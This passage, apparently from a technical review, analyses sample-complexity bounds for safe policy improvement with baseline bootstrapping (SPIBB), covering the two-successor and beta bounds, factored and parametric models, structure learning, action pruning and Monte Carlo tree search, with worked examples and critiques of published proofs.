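Substituting the second expression into the first gives the usual formula with probabilities 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If the step through x were also discounted, the corner and the square on the right would each lose another 5% of their value. The values of the original states satisfy the same equations in both models, and these equations have only one solution, so each policy has the same performance in both models.

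The logs go through the same transformation. Suppose they contain 100 attempts to move up from the corner, of which 78 succeeded, 14 left the agent in the corner and 8 took it to the right.

| State and action | Next state | True probability | Records | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, up | square above | 0.75 | 78 | 0.78 |
| Corner, up | x | 0.25 | 22 | 0.22 |
| x, τ | corner | 0.60 | 14 | 0.636 |
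| x, τ | square on the right | 0.40 | 8 | 0.364 |

The products of the new estimates also equal the original estimates, because 0.22 × 14/22 is 0.14 and 0.22 × 8/22 is 0.08. The model estimated from the transformed logs therefore gives every policy the same estimated performance as the ordinary estimated model. Wienhöft and colleagues stress that the 122 transformed records contain no more information than the original 100. The count is higher because each slip to the right is recorded twice, once as reaching x and once as leaving it.

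Moving up still has 100 records, so the fallback set does not change for any original pair. SPIBB would compute the same policy from the transformed logs as from the original ones. If M₂ is the rewritten model, the argument for safety is

ρ(π_new, M) = ρ(π_new, M₂) ≥ ρ(π_b, M₂) − ζ = ρ(π_b, M) − ζ

The two equalities follow from the transformation, and the inequality follows from a version of SPIBB's theorem for models with two successors. The transformed model appears only in the middle of this line, so an analyst can run SPIBB on the original logs with the new value of ζ.

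### The two-successor bound

In the rewritten model, the factor 2^|S| falls to 2², or 4, but the model has more states. Each of the |S||A| state-action pairs may need up to |S| − 2 auxiliary states, so the total is at most |S| + |S||A|(|S| − 2), which is less than |S|²|A|. In the running example, the original model has 25 states and the rewritten one has at most 2,325.

SPIBB's theorem has 2|S||A|2^|S|/δ inside its logarithm. Replacing |S| with |S|²|A| and 2^|S| with 4 turns this into 8|S|²|A|²/δ, and the new guarantee is

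ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

The bracket is the same estimated gain as before. Setting it to zero gives the threshold:

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ)

In the running example, the logarithm is ln(800,000), or 13.6, and the threshold is about 17.4 million records, a little over half of SPIBB's 32 million. Ten times as many states would add 2 ln 10, or 4.6, to the logarithm and 5.9 million records to the threshold, whereas SPIBB's threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

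The transformation helps whenever 2^|S| is at least 4|S||A|. With four actions, any model with seven or more states meets this condition. SPIBB's original bound remains better only for models with very few states and many actions.

Raising the limit to three or more next states per action would require fewer auxiliary states but bring back part of the exponential factor. With at most k next states, the logarithm contains 2^k/(k − 1), which equals 4 for k = 2 and k = 3 and is larger for k > 3. Wienhöft and colleagues chose two because each record then has only two possible results, which allows a more precise calculation.

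### The beta bound

For an action with two next states, the only unknown is the probability p of reaching the first one. Suppose the logs contain n records of the action, where k₁ led to the first state and k₂ to the second. With a uniform prior, as in the clinic example, the posterior for p is a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1.

Wienhöft and colleagues then take an interval that contains p with posterior probability 1 − δ_T, where δ_T is one pair's share of the failure probability δ. They prove that for a given n the interval is widest when the records split evenly. Its width is then

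1 − 2 · I⁻¹(n/2 + 1, n/2 + 1)

Here I⁻¹ is the inverse incomplete beta function, evaluated at δ_T/2. It gives the value that p falls below with probability δ_T/2 if p has a beta distribution with the two stated parameters.

They use this width as the error function. With two next states, the L1 distance is 2|p − p̂|, where p̂ is the observed frequency. If p̂ lies in the middle of the interval, p is at most half the width from it, so the L1 distance is at most the full width. When the observed split between the two states is uneven, p̂ is off-centre, but the effect is negligible at counts in the millions.

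Putting the width into the guarantee gives the beta bound:

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · (1 − 2 · I⁻¹(N∧/2 + 1, N∧/2 + 1)) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

with δ_T = δ/(|S|²|A|²). Wienhöft and colleagues print this formula in their summary table. Their Theorem 4 omits the factor 2 before I⁻¹, which must be a misprint. As I⁻¹ is always below ½ here, the printed version would give an error term of at least 40V_max in the running example, however many records the logs contained. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, restate the bound with the factor 2 and call it the best one known. Their restatement of the two-successor threshold has a slip of its own, because it divides by ζ where it should divide by ζ². At ζ = 0.1 this makes the threshold ten times too small.

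No closed formula gives N∧ for a chosen loss, so the analyst has to find it by binary search. For large counts, though, a beta distribution is close to a normal one, and the width is about z/√N∧, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ_T/2. The threshold is then approximately

N∧ ≈ 16V_max² z² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)

In the running example, δ_T is 0.00001 and z is 4.42, so the threshold is about 12.5 million samples. The two-successor bound requires more because Weissman's inequality overestimates the probability of a large error.

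If the logging policy chooses evenly between two actions in the initial state, SPIBB needs about 64 million runs before it can change anything there. The two-successor bound lowers this to about 35 million, and the beta bound to about 25 million. With the largest possible estimated gain, the thresholds would again be nine times smaller, at 1.9 million and 1.4 million records per action.

### What the uniform prior changes

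The two-successor bound is a frequentist guarantee, since Weissman's inequality holds whatever the true model is. The beta bound uses a posterior, so its 1 − δ is a probability over models, given the logs and the prior. Wienhöft and colleagues state both theorems in the same words without noting this difference.

The prior is uniform over all possible distributions of the next state. In the grid, a move can reach at most four of the 25 squares, but this prior gives probability zero to distributions in which any square is unreachable. With millions of records, the data outweigh the prior and the mismatch hardly matters.

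The frequentist interpretation also holds approximately at such counts. If p is ½, the observed frequency differs from p by more than half the interval's width in a fraction of about δ_T of possible logs, and less often for other values of p. An analyst who objects to priors could therefore accept 12.5 million as a good approximation, though the theorem does not prove it for every true model.

Wienhöft and colleagues extend the result to other beta priors. A prior with parameters α₁ and α₂ narrows the interval as if the logs had α₁ + α₂ extra records, so they suggest setting both to zero when the analyst has no prior information. But the extended result limits only the width of the interval, which may not contain the frequency that SPIBB uses. For example, if an analyst's prior treats two outcomes as equally likely, with α₁ = α₂ = 1,000, and the logs contain ten records that all had the first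 outcome, the posterior is concentrated near 0.5 while the estimated model gives that outcome a probability of 1. The error is therefore large even though the interval is narrow. The extension is safe only if the logs contain far more than α₁ + α₂ records.

### Auxiliary states with few records

In the corner example, moving up has 100 records but x has only 22, so with a threshold of 100 the move is well sampled and τ is not. Auxiliary states near the end of a long chain may have hardly any records, because the agent reaches them only after missing all the earlier next states. If the proof required N∧ records at each auxiliary state, the smaller threshold would be useless.

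Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this by putting τ in the fallback set at every auxiliary state, no matter how many records that state has. This does not reduce performance, because τ is the only action available. SPIBB's guarantee does not require accurate estimates for individual fallback pairs, so no auxiliary state has to reach the threshold.

However, this step seems to leave a gap in the proof. In SPIBB's proof, an option continues through fallback actions and ends only where the policy can choose a well-sampled action. An option that starts by moving up from the corner therefore passes through x and ends in one of three squares, as the original move did. The 2023 proof still applies Weissman's inequality with the factor for two outcomes, as if the option could end at x.

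The difference is large when an action has many possible next states. For example, in a model with 1,000 states and 4 actions, an action might lead to each state with equal probability. After a million records of that action in one state, the L1 distance between the true and estimated probabilities is typically about 0.025. The two-successor error function, √((2/N) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ)), gives 0.0065 for δ = 0.1, so the true error is almost four times the claimed limit. Rewriting the model cannot remove this error because it adds no information to the logs.

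The theorem could still be true. The loss depends on the error in the average value of the next states, which can be small even when the L1 distance is large, because errors at different states partly cancel. If the state values were fixed before logging began, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error in their average without a factor of 2^|S|. But SPIBB computes these values from the same logs, and a complete proof would have to deal with that dependence.

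The problem affects the running example less. If every pair reaches the threshold, each option in the grid is a single move with at most four possible results. Weissman's inequality then applies directly with the factor 2⁴, and the threshold is 13.3 million records. This supports the two-successor figure of 17.4 million, which is larger, but not the beta bound's 12.5 million, which is slightly smaller.

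In another respect, the published thresholds are higher than the proof requires. Both theorems divide δ among |S|²|A|² pairs, but at most |S||A| pairs need an error bound because auxiliary states are always in the fallback set, as Wienhöft and colleagues note in their proof of the beta bound. Dividing δ among |S||A| pairs would reduce the thresholds in the running example to 11.5 million and 6.9 million, if someone can close the gap.

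### More states

Wienhöft and colleagues compare the three thresholds for models of different sizes, using the running example's values for everything except the number of states. The table gives the thresholds from their formulas, in millions of records per pair.

| States | SPIBB | Two-successor bound | Beta bound | SPIBB ÷ two-successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 | 1.8 |
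| 100 | 100 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 26.8 | 21.6 | 34 |

When the number of states grows by a factor of 40, SPIBB's threshold grows by a factor of 28, while the beta bound's less than doubles. If all 4,000 pairs in the largest model had to reach the threshold, the logs would need at least 3.6 trillion records for SPIBB and 86 billion for the beta bound.

Wienhöft and colleagues write that the two-successor threshold is ten times smaller than SPIBB's at around 100 states. At that size, their formulas give a factor of 4.8 for the two-successor bound and 6.3 for the beta bound. The base of the logarithm can't explain the difference, because it cancels in the ratio. The two-successor bound reaches a factor of ten at about 250 states and the beta bound at about 180.

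The comparison also assumes that V_max is 1 for every size, which suits a task with a single reward at the end. If rewards arrive throughout a run, V_max can be as high as R_max/(1 − γ). At that maximum, all three thresholds are 400 times larger for this discount factor, and the ratios between them are unchanged.

### Experiments at matched thresholds

Thresholds in the millions are too high for an experiment, so Wienhöft and colleagues compared the bounds indirectly. They chose a threshold for SPIBB, as earlier researchers had, and calculated the admissible loss that SPIBB's theorem gives for it. Then they found the thresholds at which the two new bounds give the same loss and ran SPIBB again with each.

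The experiments used three test problems. The first was the five-by-five grid with the logging policy of Laroche and colleagues. The second was the boat problem, Wet Chicken, with a logging policy that came from Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. This policy chose actions at random but favoured those with higher values. The third was a version of Resource Gathering with 376 states, where the logging policy followed the best policy but took each of the other actions with probability 0.00001.

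| Problem | SPIBB | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Grid | 200 | 110 | 67 |
| Grid | 400 | 219 | 146 |
| Wet Chicken | 60 | 34 | 10 |
| Wet Chicken | 120 | 67 | 36 |
| Wet Chicken | 180 | 101 | 61 |
| Resource Gathering | 600 | 43 | 12 |
| Resource Gathering | 800 | 57 | 25 |
| Resource Gathering | 1,000 | 71 | 37 |

The reductions are largest on Resource Gathering because it has the most states. The logarithm in SPIBB's bound is about 271 there, compared with 19 in the two-successor bound.

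Wienhöft and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 sets of logs at every log size and reported the mean, the 10%-CVaR and the 1%-CVaR. On all three problems, lower thresholds let SPIBB begin improving on the logging policy with less data and approach the best policy sooner. SPIBB improved fastest with the beta bound, which in the grid needed about half as much data as the original threshold to begin improving. On every problem, the data needed fell roughly in line with the threshold, although the theory does not guarantee this. The naive method's CVaR was well below the logging policy's performance at several log sizes.

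These experiments run SPIBB at three thresholds, so they show, unsurprisingly, that it learns faster with a lower threshold, but they do not test the new guarantees. With a threshold of 100 in the grid, SPIBB's error term is 56, which is far too large to guarantee anything, and the matched thresholds of 55 and 27 have the same error term.

For the beta bound, even this formal match fails at small counts. The width of its interval can never exceed 1, but the L1 distance can be as large as 2. This cap is also why the beta threshold is 27% of SPIBB's at the lowest grid setting and 39% in the running example. If an action in the boat problem has ten records, all with the same outcome, then at δ = 0.1 the width is about 0.91, and the true error should exceed it with probability 0.00064%. Under the uniform prior, the actual probability is about 0.13%, roughly 200 times higher. The threshold of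 10 therefore does not have the same guarantee as SPIBB's threshold of 60, even in theory.

Lower thresholds could also make SPIBB less safe in harder problems. On random problems with a good logging policy (η = 0.9), Laroche and colleagues found that the 1%-CVaR of Π_≤b-SPIBB was poor in some cases at low thresholds, and that the algorithm became completely safe as the threshold rose. A modest loss of safety would not show very clearly in the 2023 experiments, because with 1,000 sets of logs the 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst ten runs, compared with the worst thousand in the experiments of Laroche and colleagues.

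Resource Gathering is a special case because its logging policy was already almost perfect. If the policy takes an action with probability 0.00001, collecting 600 records of that action takes about 60 million visits to its state, and collecting 12 takes 1.2 million. A lower threshold therefore saves a great deal of data, but SPIBB can at most recover the small loss caused by those rare actions.

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are still too high to be feasible in practice. With 100 states, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence takes more than 10 million records per pair. In the grid, where no policy can lose more than 0.4, the two-successor bound guarantees a smaller loss only above about 1.1 million records per pair, and the beta bound only above about 0.8 million. Engelen and colleagues wrote two years later that researchers still usually choose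 the threshold as a setting and then calculate the possible loss.

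## Using known structure to need fewer samples (2019 to 2025)

The two-successor and beta bounds reduce the number of records each state-action pair needs. Knowledge about the environment can also increase the number of records each pair has. SPIBB counts every pair separately, so in the running example a thousand moves up from one square do not help estimate a move up from the next. An analyst who knows that both moves work the same way can count each record for both.

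### States made of several variables

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) applies this idea to systems whose state consists of several variables. One of its test problems, SysAdmin, is a ring of eight computers, each either working or down. At each step the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing. This gives 2⁸ = 256 states and 9 actions, or 2,304 state-action pairs. But a machine's next condition depends only on the action and the current conditions of that machine and its two neighbours.

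A model with this property is a factored MDP. Its transition probabilities are products, with one factor for each variable:

P(s′|s,a) = P(x₁′ | parents of x₁, a) · P(x₂′ | parents of x₂, a) · …

A variable's parents are the variables that its next value depends on. Each combination of a variable, an action and a set of parent values has its own distribution over the variable's next value, called a transition component. SysAdmin has 8 × 9 × 8 = 576 components if each action is counted separately. Each set of parent values gives the condition of three machines and occurs in 32 of the 256 states, so the analyst can estimate each component from records of all 32.

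The analyst has to supply the list of parents, but the algorithm estimates the probabilities from the logs. Factored SPIBB differs from SPIBB in two ways. It multiplies the estimated components to get the estimated model, and it puts a state-action pair in the fallback set if any of the pair's components has too few records.

The threshold for a component follows from a property of products. The L1 error of a product of distributions is at most the sum of the errors of its factors. With k variables, an error of at most ε at a pair therefore requires an error of at most ε/k in each component. Weissman's inequality now applies to a single variable with v possible values, and Boole's inequality adds up the failure probabilities of all q components. The number of records each component needs is

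n ≥ (2k²/ε²) · ln(q · 2^v / δ)

The corresponding expression in SPIBB's bound is (2/ε²) · ln(|S||A|2^|S|/δ). The exponent falls from the number of states to the number of values of one variable, but the threshold gains a factor of k². The allowed loss depends on ε as it does in SPIBB.

The table applies these formulas to SysAdmin with the running example's discount factor, V_max, ζ and δ, and no estimated gain. The figures are in millions of records. The last column divides each component's requirement among the states that share it, assuming all states are equally common in the logs.

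| Machines | SPIBB, per pair | Two-successor bound, per pair | Factored, per component | Factored, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 25 | 823 | 26 |
| 16 | 58,000 | 41 | 3,700 | 0.45 |

With eight machines, the factored bound needs about a ninth as much data as SPIBB's original bound, but the two-successor bound of 2023 needs about as little without using the ring structure. With sixteen machines, the factored bound needs about 1/90 as much data as the two-successor bound, because each extra machine doubles the number of states that share a component, while k² grows much more slowly.

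Simão and Spaan illustrate the idea with three rooms in a row. The first room's next temperature depends only on the first two rooms, so its estimate can pool records with any temperature in the third. Pooling doesn't shrink the fallback set in this example, because a pair leaves the set only when all its components are well sampled. The middle room's next temperature depends on all three rooms, so its components have no more records than the full state has. In a longer row, no room depends on all the others, so pooling can shrink the set.

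A factored model can also improve a deterministic logging policy, which SPIBB cannot do. Suppose the administrator always reboots machine 2 when machines 2 and 6 are down. The logs then contain no record of rebooting machine 6 in that state, but they may contain reboots of machine 6 in other states that together cover all eight components involved. If so, the algorithm can estimate the effect of rebooting machine 6 when machines 2 and 6 are down.

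### Experiments with a known structure

Simão and Spaan tested the method on SysAdmin and on Taxi, a problem with 500 states and 6 actions in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The logging policies were softened versions of the best policy. The table shows Taxi results from logs of 50 runs, over 1,000 repetitions. The logging policy averaged −25.9.

| Method | Mean, unfactored | Mean, factored | 1% quantile, unfactored | 1% quantile, factored |
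|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −16.4 | 5.6 | −27.2 | −4.7 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | −24.4 | −5.9 | −26.5 | −9.7 |
| Π_≤b-SPIBB | −16.6 | −1.1 | −19.7 | −4.3 |

Factored Π_b-SPIBB began to improve on the logging policy with 20 runs, compared with 50 for the ordinary version. Factored Π_≤b-SPIBB needed only 5. The naive method also improved with the known structure. At 50 runs, it had the best mean and its 1% quantile was far above the logging policy's performance, so the fallback rule was no longer needed. The rule mattered on smaller logs, where the naive method did worse than the logging policy.

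In another SysAdmin experiment, the logging policy always took the action with the second-highest value. Only the factored methods improved on it. Their average L1 error fell to about 0.5, which is still large but was low enough for some pairs to leave the fallback set at the chosen threshold.

The thresholds were 10 records per pair and 20 per component on Taxi, and 50 per pair and 10 per component on SysAdmin. Simão and Spaan searched for the lowest values that kept each algorithm safe in simulation, so these are tuned settings, as in the earlier SPIBB experiments. In SysAdmin, the threshold of 10 records per component is tens of millions of times smaller than the theoretical one.

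### Learning the structure from the logs

An expert may not know which variables affect which, especially when there are many. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, replace the expert's list with a search for each variable's parents, the variables that affect it. The analyst gives only an upper limit d on the number of parents. The search considers every set of d variables, so a ring of nine machines with d = 3 has 84 candidate sets for each machine and action.

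They tried two search methods from earlier research on exploration. One, called SL, uses the fact that once a variable's true parents are known, other variables add no information about it. SL combines a candidate parent set with each of the other candidates in turn and estimates the variable's distribution from each combination. It accepts the candidate if all the estimates agree to within a tolerance and are based on enough records.

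The other method, k-meteorologists, scores the candidates on their predictions. For each logged transition, a candidate's error is (1 − p)², where p is the probability it gave to what happened. After two candidates have disagreed a set number of times, the method discards the one with the larger total error. It produces an estimate when the remaining candidates agree.

Both methods either return a distribution that is accurate with high probability or give no answer. A pair goes into the fallback set if the search gives no answer for at least one of its variables. With k variables and |A| actions, each search gets an error limit of ε/k and a failure probability of δ/(k|A|), so the errors add up to at most ε and the failure probabilities to at most δ. δ therefore includes the chance of picking a wrong structure, provided that the limit d is right and the variables' next values are independent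 of one another given the current state and action.

The theorem then relies on SPIBB's proof for the rest, but that proof does not cover how this algorithm treats fallback pairs. Unlike SPIBB, the algorithm has no distribution for these pairs, so a run in the estimated model ends when it reaches one. This can make a good route look worthless. Suppose the logging policy often goes left, where many rarely logged actions all lead to a reward a few steps later, and sometimes goes right, where a smaller reward is certain. In the estimated model, every run to the left ends before the reward, so the algorithm goes right, no matter how many times going left was logged.

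In a simulated stock market, an algorithm that knew the structure needed about 50 runs to find the best policy. Structure learning with k-meteorologists needed 200, and ordinary SPIBB needed 10,000. On Taxi, structure learning was slightly slower than ordinary SPIBB. Taxi has only four variables, and the dependencies between them do not fit this kind of model well. Each setting had 50 repetitions, so the reported 1% quantile is close to the worst repetition and is weak evidence about rare failures.

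### Moves that share a probability

Factored models need a state with separate variables. Engelen and colleagues instead use a parametric MDP, which suits the grid. The analyst writes each transition probability as a polynomial in unknown parameters. In their version of the grid, a move goes in the intended direction with probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. The analyst doesn't know p but knows that it is the same everywhere.

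Parametric SPIBB compares the polynomials of different state-action pairs. If two pairs have the same set of polynomials, it adds their counts together, both to estimate the probabilities and to decide whether the pairs reach the threshold. If walls leave the agent where it is and the goal ends the run, the 96 pairs in the five-by-five grid fall into three groups:

| Move | Probabilities | Pairs |
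|---|---|---|
| Any move from a square that is not a corner | p and three of (1 − p)/3 | 84 |
| From a corner, away from the walls | p, (1 − p)/3 and 2(1 − p)/3 | 6 |
| From a corner, into a wall | (1 + 2p)/3 and two of (1 − p)/3 | 6 |

Suppose the threshold is 200 and the logs contain only 12 attempts to move up from the centre, of which 7 went up, 2 left and 3 right. SPIBB puts this pair in the fallback set. But if the 84 pairs in its group have 5,000 records in total, and the agent moved as intended in 3,760 of them, parametric SPIBB estimates p as 0.752 and gives each slip a probability of 0.083. Every pair in the group then counts as well sampled, including any that the logging policy has never tried.

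The same saving applies to the theoretical thresholds. If the records are evenly spread, meeting the beta bound's threshold of 12.5 million records takes only about 150,000 from each pair in the large group and about 2.1 million from each corner pair.

Parametric SPIBB does not use everything the analyst knows about the corner pairs. With 5,000 records, p can be estimated to within about 0.01, and every probability in the corners follows from p. The method does not apply this estimate to the corners because their polynomials are different. Engelen and colleagues explain that reusing parameter estimates across groups can produce contradictions. Suppose one action succeeds with probability x, another with probability y, and a third has three outcomes with probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y. If the few records of the first two actions are all successes, the estimates of x and y are both 1, and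 the third action's probabilities become 1, 1 and −1, which is not a valid distribution.

### Rejecting actions without data

Before looking at any logs, Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that can never be optimal. The analyst has to know the rewards and which next states are possible, but not their probabilities.

Their game-based method computes two extreme values for each state. For the antagonistic value, aVal, an opponent picks the worst possible next state after every action. For the cooperative value, cVal, a helper picks the best one:

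aVal(s) = max over a of min over s′ of [ R(s,a) + γ · aVal(s′) ]

cVal(s) = max over a of max over s′ of [ R(s,a) + γ · cVal(s′) ]

The best policy's true value lies between the two, whatever the probabilities are. If action a leads to less than aVal(s) even with the best possible luck from then on, no optimal policy takes a in s, so the method removes it. In one example, the agent can guarantee a value of 0 in the starting state, while another action leads to a loop of penalties worth about −182 at best, so the method removes that action.

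The method can remove an action even if its best possible value only equals what the agent can guarantee elsewhere. In the same example, a further action is worth exactly 0 even with the best luck. The agent can guarantee 0 by another route and, with probability 1, eventually gets a lucky step that raises its value above 0. The expected value of that route is therefore strictly above 0, so the method removes the action.

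These bounds are crude when an action has both very good and very bad outcomes. In a simplified version of another example, a good state is worth 200, a bad one is worth −50, and γ is 0.9. Action b leads to the good state with probability p and action a with probability p²; otherwise, each leads to the bad state.

| | Worst luck | Best luck | Expected value | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | −45 | 180 | 225p² − 45 | 11.25 |
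| Action b | −45 | 180 | 225p − 45 | 67.5 |

The game-based method cannot distinguish the two actions because their extremes are the same. But b is better for every p strictly between 0 and 1, because p is then larger than p².

Engelen and colleagues detect such cases with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of formulas. They give it the equations for the values of all states and actions, with the parameters as unknowns, and add the condition that action a is at least as good as every other action in its state. If no parameter values satisfy these formulas, a can never be optimal. In the example, the formulas require p² ≥ p, which no p between 0 and 1 satisfies.

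This method is far too slow at present. Engelen and colleagues ran two solvers on a single state-action pair of the 25-state grid. One took six hours to establish that the pair could not be removed, and the other had not produced a result after twelve. At six hours each, the grid's 100 pairs would take 25 days. The researchers used the solvers' default settings, and their formulas grow with the square of the model's size, so a better encoding might help.

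### How far the gains extend

Engelen and colleagues write in their abstract that their techniques increase data efficiency by multiple orders of magnitude, and in their conclusion they give the increase as two orders. They tested SPIBB with pooled counts, with game-based pruning and with both on five problems, using 1,024 sets of logs at each size and a threshold of 200.

| Problem | States | Pooling has an effect | Pruning has an effect |
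|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25 | yes | no |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | yes | no |
| Pac-Man | 498 | no | yes |
| Taxi | 501 | yes | yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | yes | no |

Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in the grid and in rock-paper-scissors, and pruning reduced it by a factor of about 100 in Taxi and Pac-Man. Combining them worked best on Taxi, the only problem where both had an effect.

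These gains depend on how much of the model repeats. In the rock-paper-scissors problem, a game lasts 20 rounds and the opponent's choice depends only on the player's previous move, so almost all of the 3,963 state-action pairs fall into three groups. If the player's moves are evenly mixed, each group reaches 200 records after about 30 games, whereas SPIBB needs 200 records in each state. In the grid, the gain can exceed a factor of 100 with only 96 pairs because pooling helps the rarest pairs most. In Taxi, each of the 300 parameters occurs on only one transition, out of the initial state, so the pooling must come from moves whose probabilities the analyst already knows. A system in which every action has its own unknown probabilities would gain nothing, as happened with Pac-Man.

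The logging policies also suited the pruning method. Engelen and colleagues made them by computing the best policy and moving a small share of its probability, 5% in Taxi and Pac-Man, to the other actions. These policies perform worse than the best one only because of the other actions, and pruning removes some of those actions without needing any records. A real logging policy may have worse faults than occasional random moves.

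Pooling also made the worst runs worse. In Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, the 1%-CVaR or 10%-CVaR sometimes fell below the logging policy's performance, and it fell further with pooled counts than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues explain that with pooled counts, a wrong estimate affects many pairs at once. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect while keeping the gain in data efficiency.

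They also report that every loss stayed within the admissible loss ζ, but ζ was too large for this to mean much. For δ = 0.05, ζ was about 41 in rock-paper-scissors, where game scores range from −20 to 20, so no loss can exceed 40. At the higher threshold, ζ was 19. In Taxi, it was about 2,895.

### Pooled counts and SPIBB's proof

Engelen and colleagues state that pooling leaves SPIBB's proof intact because it only merges identical experiments. The experiments are identical for a single step, but the proof also relies on how the logged runs continued after each well-sampled pair. With pooled counts, a pair's records may come from other states, where the runs continued differently.

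The clinic example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each treatment has two steps, in which the doctor chooses a drug and then the patient waits for the result. The choice has a certain outcome, since a patient prescribed C is then on C. All three choices therefore have the same label, a probability of 1, so they share 1,000 records and none of them is in the fallback set. The recovery rate on C is still estimated from two patients, so waiting while on C is in the fallback set. But waiting is the only action available to a patient on C, so copying the logging policy there doesn't limit how often the new policy prescribes C.

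If both patients recovered, parametric SPIBB gives C to everyone, so it does not meet the guarantee, and neither does the naive method. Raising the threshold does not fix this, because a larger clinic could reach any threshold for the choices while C stayed just as rare. Ordinary SPIBB avoids the problem by counting the two choices of C separately.

The guarantee is sound if every pair reaches the threshold after pooling, because all the transition estimates are then accurate and the proof no longer depends on how the logged runs continued. In the grid, this requires enough records in only three groups. Simão and Spaan's proof for the factored method also bounds only the error of a single step, so that method has the same weakness, and the same condition removes it.

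Pruning raises a separate problem, because the guarantee compares the new policy with the logging policy and not with the best one. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or enter a room. In the room, a button gives a sure reward of 2, and a lottery gives a reward of 3 one time in a hundred. The logging policy takes the 1 half the time and otherwise enters the room, where it always plays the lottery, for an average reward of about 0.5. Pruning removes the sure 1, because the agent can get more by entering the room and pressing the button. But the logs contain no record of the button, so SPIBB keeps playing the lottery, and the new policy's average reward is about 0.03.

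### When the assumed structure is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the analyst's description of the system is correct. The failure probability δ covers unrepresentative logs and errors in the parents found by structure learning, but no other errors in the description.

In the running example's grid, an analyst might mistakenly treat the agent's next row and column as independent given the current square and the move. An intended move up changes the row with probability 0.8 and the column with probability 0.2, but never both. The factored model multiplies the two distributions, so it gives the agent a 16% chance of moving diagonally and a 16% chance of staying put, neither of which can happen away from the walls. The L1 distance between this model and the true one is 0.64 even with unlimited data, while the threshold formula would give an error close to 0.

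More data can then make matters worse, because more pairs leave the fallback set and the algorithm relies more on the wrong model.

Pooling has the same weakness. Suppose one square of the slippery grid is icier than the rest, and moves there succeed 30% of the time instead of 75%. If 12 of the 5,000 records come from that square, the pooled estimate is still about 75%, and the new policy may cross the square as if it were no icier than the others.

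An analyst can check the assumption by comparing each pair's frequencies with the pooled ones. If 4 of the 12 moves on the ice succeeded, the probability of a result that low on ordinary floor is about 0.3%. But among 84 pairs with 12 records each, the probability that at least one would look this bad by chance is about one in five. The check is also weakest for pairs with only one or two records, where pooling makes the most difference.

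## Large state spaces and neural networks (2019 to 2026)

Pooling counts helps only where parts of a system repeat. Even with pooled counts, SPIBB still plans for every state in the estimated model. As the number of states grows, this planning takes too much computation, and each state-action pair has fewer records.

SysAdmin, the ring of computers from the previous section, has both problems. A full table of estimated transition probabilities has |S|²|A| entries. At eight bytes each, they take up 1.7 gigabytes for 12 machines and 7.5 gigabytes for 13. With 35 machines, SysAdmin has 34 billion states and 1.2 trillion state-action pairs. Logs of 5,000 runs with 15 steps each contain only 75,000 records, so almost every pair is missing from them.

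The theoretical thresholds are also too high to meet. With the running example's V_max, ζ, δ and discount factor, SPIBB's theorem requires about 30 quadrillion records per state-action pair for 35 machines. The two-successor bound requires about 77 million, but the gap in its proof matters most when an action has many possible next states, as it does here. Counting doesn't work at all with continuous measurements, as in the helicopter simulation.

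### Planning only from the current state

*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) presents MCTS-SPIBB, an algorithm that uses Monte Carlo tree search to plan only for the states that its simulations reach. It simulates many runs from the system's current state, chooses an action, observes the real next state and searches again.

The simulations use the estimated model and apply SPIBB's restriction at every step:

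1. Add up the logging policy's probabilities for the fallback actions in the simulated state. With that total probability, draw one of them in the same proportions as the logging policy.
2. Otherwise, take the well-sampled action with the highest average return so far plus a bonus, 2C_p√(ln n(s)/n(s,a)). Here n counts simulated visits, not logged ones. The constant C_p sets the size of the bonus, which makes the search try actions it has rarely simulated.
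3. Draw the next state from the estimated model and repeat, until discounting makes later rewards negligible. In states that earlier simulations have not yet added to the tree, choose well-sampled actions at random.
4. After m simulations, give each fallback action its logging probability and give the rest to the well-sampled action with the highest average return.

In the four-action state from the SPIBB section, actions 1 and 4 are in the fallback set, with logging probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Of 1,000 simulations, about 100 start with action 1, 200 with action 4 and 700 with action 2 or 3. If the search correctly finds that action 3 is better than action 2, the resulting policy is the same as SPIBB's, with probabilities 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2 for actions 1 to 4.

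Restricting only the first action would not be enough, because the search would then value each action by the return an unrestricted policy could get afterwards, including rewards that exist only in the estimated model.

### What an unfinished search guarantees

Castellini and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the current state converges to its value under SPIBB's policy as the number of simulations m grows. The error shrinks roughly as (ln m)/m, times a factor that grows with the number of actions and the depth of the tree. One step of the proof replaces the share of simulations that take fallback actions with its long-run value, so the rate is best read as approximate for finite m, although the convergence still holds.

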